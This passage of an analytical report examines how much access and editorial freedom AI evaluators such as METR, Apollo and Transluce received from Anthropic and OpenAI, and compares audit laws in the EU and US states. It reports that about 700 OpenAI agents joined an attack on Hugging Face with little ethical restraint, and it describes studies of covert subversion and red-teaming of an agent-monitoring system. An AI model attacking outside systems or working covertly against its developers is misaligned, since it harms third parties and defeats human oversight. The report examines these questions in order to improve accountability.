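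OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how the main model had been trained and used.

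The investigators calculated that resets of the agents' computing environments had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. They thought this estimate was too high and settled on 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers had to take the adjustment on trust. The lower figure may well be right, since it is consistent with the investigators' separate check of who wrote each message.

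Besides its redactions, OpenAI gave several rounds of feedback, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before both were published on 26 August. OpenAI could therefore write its report knowing what the investigators would publish, but they had no chance to respond to OpenAI's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the independent one at 91.

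OpenAI, like some other developers, kept control over confidential information. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing such information without the developer's consent.

### How far to trust the investigators' assurances

At the top of their report, the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. This assurance is useful, but it covers only OpenAI's redactions, not subjects outside the agreed scope or how the investigators chose to word what remained.

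They admitted that worry about future invitations had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Even if OpenAI removed nothing else of importance, the report may already have been milder than it would otherwise have been.

The leverage condition describes this pressure, but the investigators seem to have been thinking of the public as well as themselves, since with fewer invitations everyone would know less about later incidents.

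There are good reasons to trust the main findings. The investigators volunteered the admission, which a team trying to please OpenAI would probably have left out. They repeatedly asked for missing data and reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that ethical concerns had rarely held them back. They also said they stood by their substantive conclusions despite the pressure, but this is weaker evidence because Moore and colleagues found that people tend to underestimate their own bias.

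The report is probably most reliable about what the agents did, because the investigators could check much of this against transcripts and messages. Its tone and emphasis deserve more caution, because the investigators changed both after OpenAI's feedback.

Their praise for OpenAI has a factual basis. The company tripled their time on site, gave them more than four times as many transcripts as they had after the first visit, and enabled them to analyse the transcripts much faster. But they also called the exercise an excellent precedent, and if they hope other developers will follow it, they have a reason to describe it warmly, so the dates and numbers are better evidence of the access than the praise is.

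Some readers thought the terms were unacceptable however well OpenAI had behaved within them. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access comparable to that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and a law requiring it if companies wouldn't agree.

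Even under the same terms, a published log of the changes OpenAI requested, like the one Promontory had to keep, would have let readers judge whether an edit for "tone" corrected an unfair sentence or weakened an accurate one.

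## The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI made with evaluators in 2026

On 12 September 2026, a little over two weeks after METR and Redwood published their report on the Hugging Face attack, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed bringing evaluators inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Amodei also said evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

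Both companies privately asked for more control than this. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October the companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

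These replies contradict the sources only slightly. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports, and OpenAI's denial covered only approval of the full text. A company that can't reject a whole report can still control much of it if the company alone decides which facts are confidential.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

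### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It is developing three tiers of access, as Reuters reported:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
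- In the highest tier, they have employee-level access and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

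Starting this way makes some sense, because a newcomer may misunderstand what it sees and hasn't yet shown that it can keep secrets. But SecureBio has to write its review knowing that Anthropic, the company it is assessing, will then decide whether to promote it. In the leverage condition, the hope of promotion raises R, the value of continued access. Anthropic could also refuse to approve a harsh review. It has announced that SecureBio is writing one, so readers would probably notice if no review appeared. They would be much less likely to notice if SecureBio softened its review to get it approved.

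METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Six of its staff have employee-level access to Anthropic, along with company hardware and office space. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (the risks that models will act against their developers' intentions).

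Using Anthropic's hardware could also keep confidential files off METR's own computers. An August post in METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at METR earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they didn't reach anything sensitive, but the incidents show why a developer might want to keep its secrets on its own hardware.

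Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

News reports differ on how the agreement treats customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. The fuller Reuters story says these are off limits to METR. UA.News and an earlier version of the Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, say Anthropic can redact them from METR's reports.

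This difference could affect METR's conclusions. Suppose Anthropic redesigned a model so that it did more of its reasoning internally and less in text that people can monitor. If METR could read about the change but not disclose it, METR could still raise its risk estimate and say that the reasons were confidential. If METR couldn't read about the change, it might give the new model the same rating as the old one.

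Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to the comparison, arguing in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. The comparison is also legally weak because Anthropic, unlike a national bank, chose its examiners and gave them access voluntarily.

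The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in September, the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still under discussion.

In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models. The minimum conditions that evaluators published in September rule out other significant business between an evaluator and a developer, so Faculty probably could not meet them. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. His staff may be independent, but a reader could reasonably doubt whether a firm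 that earns money from Claude would want to publish a damaging report about it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. It said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). What each assessor receives depends on its task.

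Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

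**Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether the company's models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. OpenAI and Apollo have split this into four claims to check:

1. Training didn't give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests don't provoke it.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
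4. A model's reasoning would reveal it.

Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would compromise intellectual property. Outsiders would struggle to check whether any of these reasons applied. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement also contains the terms.

The rule about involving OpenAI applies even when an employee approaches Apollo, unless that employee is on the approved list. A worried engineer who isn't on the list therefore can't have a detailed conversation with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. This could discourage the people an assessor would most like to hear from. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR.

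Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a team switched off a safeguard to meet a deadline. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. If Apollo can't get the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers what the engineer said.

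This rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. Financial auditors also ask management to confirm important statements in writing. But it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence it would otherwise find hardest to control, and it is most restrictive when OpenAI also controls the records that could confirm the employee's account.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

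**Transluce** published the most detailed terms. From early December, its staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought. Transluce says this access is not comparable to what employees have. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

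OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This could help readers see what to question, for example if every request OpenAI declined concerned the same model.

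Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Suppose OpenAI's tests detect nine out of ten cases of deception in a released model, but only four out of ten in an internal one. Transluce could publish only the first figure, so its report could be accurate but leave readers too confident in OpenAI's tests. The restriction is especially problematic if, as Apollo argues, evaluators need to examine models long before release.

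Transluce has one route around OpenAI's management, through the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can bring it disputes over access or redactions, a right similar to a financial auditor's right to bypass the finance director. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, and the public may not learn what it does with the findings.

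METR and OpenAI plan two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, though they have only preliminarily agreed on the monitoring assessment. For the alignment assessment, METR will be able to sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the training run it is examining. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted independent experimenters to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

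In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaving agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

**Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training to help OpenAI monitor and debug the runs. ITPro quotes OpenAI saying that the "primary audience" is its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. This makes Goodfire closer to a consultant than to an auditor. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less independent evidence about them than an audit would.

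### The terms side by side

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | Review one chapter of a risk report | Narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic's middle tier | Not specific to one evaluator | More information than the lowest tier | No approval needed. Evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| METR at Anthropic (highest tier) | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with roughly the access of risk-assessment staff. Reports differ on whether they can see customer data, privileged material and architecture | No veto over findings. METR can publicly challenge narrowly defined redactions |
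| Apollo at OpenAI | Assess whether models could subvert their developers' intentions | Six people for four months, with selected models and records. Approved employees only, unless OpenAI is involved | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. It must attest to employees' statements that Apollo can't verify |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review internal alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI approves staff and requests for more access | OpenAI can request redactions. No results on internal-only models. Transluce publishes refused requests |
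| METR at OpenAI | Assess alignment in the largest reinforcement learning run, and probably monitoring later | Sampled checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training | Internal models and systems | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

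METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous of these, but they are not typical of the company's agreements. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, whereas OpenAI says it doesn't require evaluators to get permission. OpenAI puts more restrictions on whom assessors can talk to than Anthropic does, but its agreement with Transluce has the clearest promise to reveal refused requests.

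Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. Some variation makes sense, because an expert in model internals doesn't need the same records as someone reviewing a monitoring system. But varying the terms also lets a company give its deepest access to the evaluator with the least troublesome question. A standard list of clauses, with reasons for each exception, would make that easier to spot.

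### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the first major report after Anthropic's October announcement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

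The main public evidence is an Anthropic index that combines scores from many tests of its models. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training didn't cause the acceleration. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI but stressed that this figure was uncertain.

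Access to newer, unreleased models raised METR's figure above the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in its documentation for the Haiku 5.5 model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

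METR also had data on computing, training efficiency and staffing, and conducted about 15 interviews. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed in advance but excluded particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew more about measuring the acceleration than anyone else at the company. Their help probably improved the analysis, but it also meant that METR relied on them to explain much of what it saw.

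In informal polls on Slack, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

In the assessment, METR found no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. If Anthropic had ended the project a few weeks earlier, METR might have sincerely reported a different view.

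### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks and replaced the detailed description of the data METR had seen with a summary. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the secrets they were meant to protect.

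METR was still free to publish its broadest conclusions, but it warned that the public couldn't assess the evidence independently and would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reported. The problem was worse because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different estimate if they had been able to read it.

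Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, many of which matched his own. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

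McCandlish's safety argument is plausible, because publishing a training method that doubles the speed of progress at one company could double it at several others. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Someone with access to the full report and no stake in the company could judge this better. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the evidence without giving it to rivals.

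McCandlish also said that this project began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it, so the November report is not a test of the terms Anthropic announced in October. Those terms appear to allow redaction on much narrower grounds. Evidence about what speeds up research doesn't obviously count as customer data, privileged material or model architecture, so Anthropic might find it harder to remove the same evidence from a report by METR's embedded team. The published descriptions of these categories are too brief to be sure, and "architecture" could cover a lot.

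### The gap between two versions of a risk report

On the same day, METR published a separate review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read the public report, a private version, and other non-public data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

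Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

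The public statement was arguably true, since 1.97 is less than two. But someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and wouldn't have known that Anthropic took seriously the possibility of exceeding two. The difference could also have mattered for policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

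METR could identify the problem only because it had read the private version. An evaluator restricted to public documents would have had no reason to question the wording.

### Control over evidence and control over conclusions

A company with the right to approve publication can block an evaluator's conclusions, while one with only a right to redact can withhold just the evidence behind them. Anthropic has approval rights over SecureBio's review. For METR's November assessment, it could only redact evidence, and it redacted heavily.

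METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is good evidence that this distinction can matter in practice. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and METR told readers that the report had understated an important trend. If Anthropic had been able to approve METR's text, it could have removed the criticism or negotiated a milder version, and nobody outside the two organizations would have known.

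The November assessment was an easier test, however, because Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building its successors, and many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's. Investors might even welcome the news that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast. We still don't know how either company would react to a finding that its leaders rejected and that threatened its revenue.

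A veto over evidence can also limit conclusions. METR said the redactions restricted how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, so readers received a less precise answer than METR could have given. OpenAI's ban on results about internal-only models goes further. It looks like protection for confidential information but works as a veto over conclusions about those models. Transluce can publish its judgement of OpenAI's tests, but not how well they work on a particular internal model.

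Readers can check some of METR's claims more easily than others. They can compare its estimate of about two with the published index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, though they still have to trust Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models. They have much less evidence for checking METR's view that there are no major bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted much of the supporting analysis.

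METR could have softened even its estimate of about two without outsiders noticing. If METR had privately settled on 2.5 and published 2 to avoid friction with Anthropic, the public index, with its range of 1.5 to 2.8, would be consistent with either figure. In the leverage condition, the redactions lower d, the chance that anyone outside would discover the change. There is no sign that METR did this, and Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so the result doesn't look like one the team set out to confirm.

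METR is also in a stronger position than many evaluators to resist such pressure. It is funded by donations, and had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. It works with several developers, so it would still have other work if one of them stopped inviting it. But donors can't provide access to Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR needed to produce this estimate.

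## What AI and platform laws give auditors

A law can require a company to hire an auditor but let the company decide what the auditor sees. In the UK, financial audits are compulsory and auditors have a legal right to the company's records, while AI evaluators mostly have neither protection. Recent laws on online platforms and frontier AI provide parts of this protection. They differ on whether an audit is compulsory, who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor has a right of access, what happens if the company refuses, and who sees the full report.

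### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Of these laws, the EU's Digital Services Act gives hired auditors the widest access. It sets special duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which have applied to the first of these companies since August 2023. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reprints Article 37, which requires each company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, including assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society.

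The company has to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer oral or written questions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* extends this to computer systems, testing environments, staff and subcontractors. Before the audit starts, the company must also hand over a description of its internal controls, any risk analysis it has done and an explanation of its algorithms. These documents help an auditor who wouldn't otherwise know what to ask for.

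An auditor checking whether a video platform recommends extreme diets to 14-year-olds could run the recommendation system in a test environment, compare the results with the platform's logs, and question the engineers who built it. Apollo Research doesn't have the same freedom to question OpenAI's engineers.

The platform still chooses and pays its auditor. Article 37 bans fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform. The auditor also can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. These rules reduce the auditor's financial ties to the platform, but the platform can still replace a strict auditor the following year.

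The European Commission also barred a platform from using its contract with an auditor to influence the auditor's methods, and it required the auditor to choose its samples without interference. The auditor has to attach the contract to its report and disclose any changes made during the audit. Readers of a platform audit can therefore check the contract for restrictions, which readers of the drug trial papers usually couldn't do.

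If the auditor can't examine something, its report must explain why. The auditor also assesses whether the company complied with Article 37 itself, so it could issue a negative finding against a platform for obstructing the audit. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, a page advertising the firm's audit services, puts the maximum fine for breaking the act at 6% of global annual turnover.

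The platform and the auditor may still disagree about whether the auditor needs a particular file. Their contract must include a procedure for resolving disputes, but the platform helps write it, and an auditor who wants to keep the client may never use it.

The platform must publish a version of the audit report within three months, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but it can leave out confidential information. The Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report, so the platform can't cite trade secrets to keep the auditor's evidence from its regulator.

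### The Commission's right to examine AI models

The EU's AI Act doesn't require frontier developers to undergo regular audits, but Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

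It can use this power if the documents a developer has supplied aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the act. It can also investigate models that may pose risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An expert appointed under Article 92 wouldn't depend on the developer for access or future work, but might hesitate to disappoint the Commission if they wanted to be appointed again. The Commission's power to appoint experts also protects the public only if the Commission uses it, and Article 92 sets no minimum number of evaluations.

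METR and Apollo can't use Article 92 to demand access for their own assessments. Even if the Commission appointed them, the right of access would cover only the evaluation it requested. The Commission would receive the results and have to protect the developer's confidential information, and Article 92 doesn't require it to publish a report.

In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models and to give those evaluators adequate access, information and time.

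The two main exceptions let a developer skip an outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is easier to use when few evaluators exist. A developer could also make its search fail by setting confidentiality terms that good evaluators won't accept, although it would then have to account for the missing evaluation when judging the model's risk.

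The developer initially decides what access is adequate, but it has to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, with any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office has much more basis to question that decision if the evaluators report restrictions on their access, such as having only two days or being unable to see the model's reasoning.

### Illinois will require audits from 2028

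Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state's House passed it 110–0 and its Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Illinois is the only one of the three states with AI safety laws, alongside California and New York, to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Audits begin a year later, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The requirement applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies.

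Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the findings and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define a financial interest. An auditor's shares in the developer would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would. The Digital Services Act is stricter on this point because it explicitly bans related consulting work.

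The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the act. An auditor could therefore compare the public and private versions of a risk report. METR could do this only because Anthropic agreed.

The right is still narrower than the one platform auditors have in the EU. It covers materials, but the act doesn't mention staff interviews or tests of the developer's systems. An auditor could argue that it needs both to do the audit properly, but the act provides no quick way to settle the dispute. If a developer offered a written description of its monitoring system but refused to let the auditor test it, the auditor might have to accept the description, give up the job or complain to the state.

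Developers may also impose security measures, such as making the auditor read files on their premises and forbidding notes and copies. These restrictions could prevent a serious leak, but an auditor who reads 300 pages of incident records without taking notes will struggle to write a precise report. The Digital Services Act doesn't allow confidentiality requirements to harm the audit. The Illinois General Assembly didn't include a similar limit on security measures.

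### What an Illinois auditor checks

An Illinois audit covers compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. Each developer writes its own framework, which describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore find that a developer fully followed an undemanding framework, and readers might mistake this for a finding that its models are safe.

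One of the rules bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. To check a claim that a model is unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon, an auditor would need to see the developer's internal tests of that ability. A determined auditor could cite this rule to justify requests for much of the evidence behind a developer's safety claims, but another might check only that the developer had published the required documents.

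The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. The act doesn't explicitly require a list of what the developer refused to provide, so readers might not learn that something was withheld. The act doesn't prohibit auditors from listing refusals, so they could make such a list a condition of taking the work.

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The General Assembly listed failure to have an audit as a violation, but not refusal to give the auditor access. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the required access doesn't meet the law's audit requirement. That argument seems reasonable because the access rule is in the same subsection, but no court will have considered it before the audits begin.

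A $1 million fine under the Illinois law would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer it covers. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act, 6% of annual revenue, would cost the same company $30 million. A large developer might decide that keeping a file secret was worth far more than the Illinois fine, especially if releasing it would reveal how to train a better model.

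Employees are another possible source of evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois protects whistleblowers more strongly than California does, and notes that New York's law has no such protection. Illinois protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to the auditor. Unless another law protects reports to the auditor, an engineer who knows about a missing file would be safer telling the attorney general.

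### Who can read the Illinois report

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets, information protected by other laws, and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it removed.

Illinois officials can ask the developer for access to the auditor's report, but the developer may still make the permitted redactions. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so it evidently expected officials to obtain some of them. They might get one during a lawsuit, for example. But the state regulator has no automatic right to the complete report, unlike the European Commission, which has that right for platforms' audit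 reports.

Developers must keep the unredacted report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. This could help investigators after an accident, and it makes it more likely that findings the developer redacted will come out. It wouldn't help if the auditor had left a finding out of the full report.

Developers could comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois requirements, but only if Illinois had designated that law as a substitute. Illinois could designate only a law that required independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. The proposed FRONTIER Act would have to meet that standard before a developer could use it to avoid an Illinois audit.

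### Voluntary schemes in California and Washington

California approved two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. One of them, *SB 813*, covers independent verification organisations, bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating the organisations.

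The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) confirms that it was enacted, and CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The register could help a developer's customers avoid unqualified auditors, but registration doesn't oblige anyone to give an auditor access to files.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers a stronger reason to volunteer for certification. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise. Developers might have opened up more of their systems to get this protection, but they would also have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, much as Californian drivers gave more business to lenient garages. The final version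 drops the presumption, which weakens both incentives.

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but not to have an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require one either. Both laws can help evaluators by making developers publish claims that outsiders can test, but evaluators need the developer's permission to check those claims against internal records.

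The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes a commitment to outside auditing. Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

OpenAI has linked its assessors' agreements to the Accord. A signatory can therefore claim to be keeping its promise while choosing the assessors and setting their access terms. If it refuses them a file, they can complain to the company or the public, but they have no legal right to the file.

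The table compares these laws and agreements. "Full report" means the version before the company makes redactions.

| Law or agreement | Is an audit required? | Who chooses the auditor? | Right of access | After a refusal | Who sees the full report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, applied to the first platforms in 2023 | Yes, every year | The platform | Data, systems, staff and premises | The report explains what the auditor couldn't examine. Fines of up to 6% of turnover | The Commission and national regulator |
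| EU AI Act, Article 92, enforceable since August 2026 | No, the Commission decides when to evaluate | The Commission | The model, including source code | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice, published in 2025 | For signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer | A promise of adequate access | The AI Office can question the developer's compliance | The developer, with available reports going to the AI Office |
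| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | The developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | No separate penalty. Up to $1 million for failing to have the audit, then $3 million | The developer. The state gets a redacted copy |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, enacted in September 2026 | No | The developer, if it wants an assessment | SB 813's official summary lists no duty for developers to give access | The developer can decline the assessment | SB 813's official summary sets no rule for individual assessments |
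| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Not applicable | None for private auditors | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| White House Accord, signed in September 2026 | Promised, but not legally binding | Companies, so far | No legal right | No legal penalty | No legal rule |

### What happened when platforms had to open up

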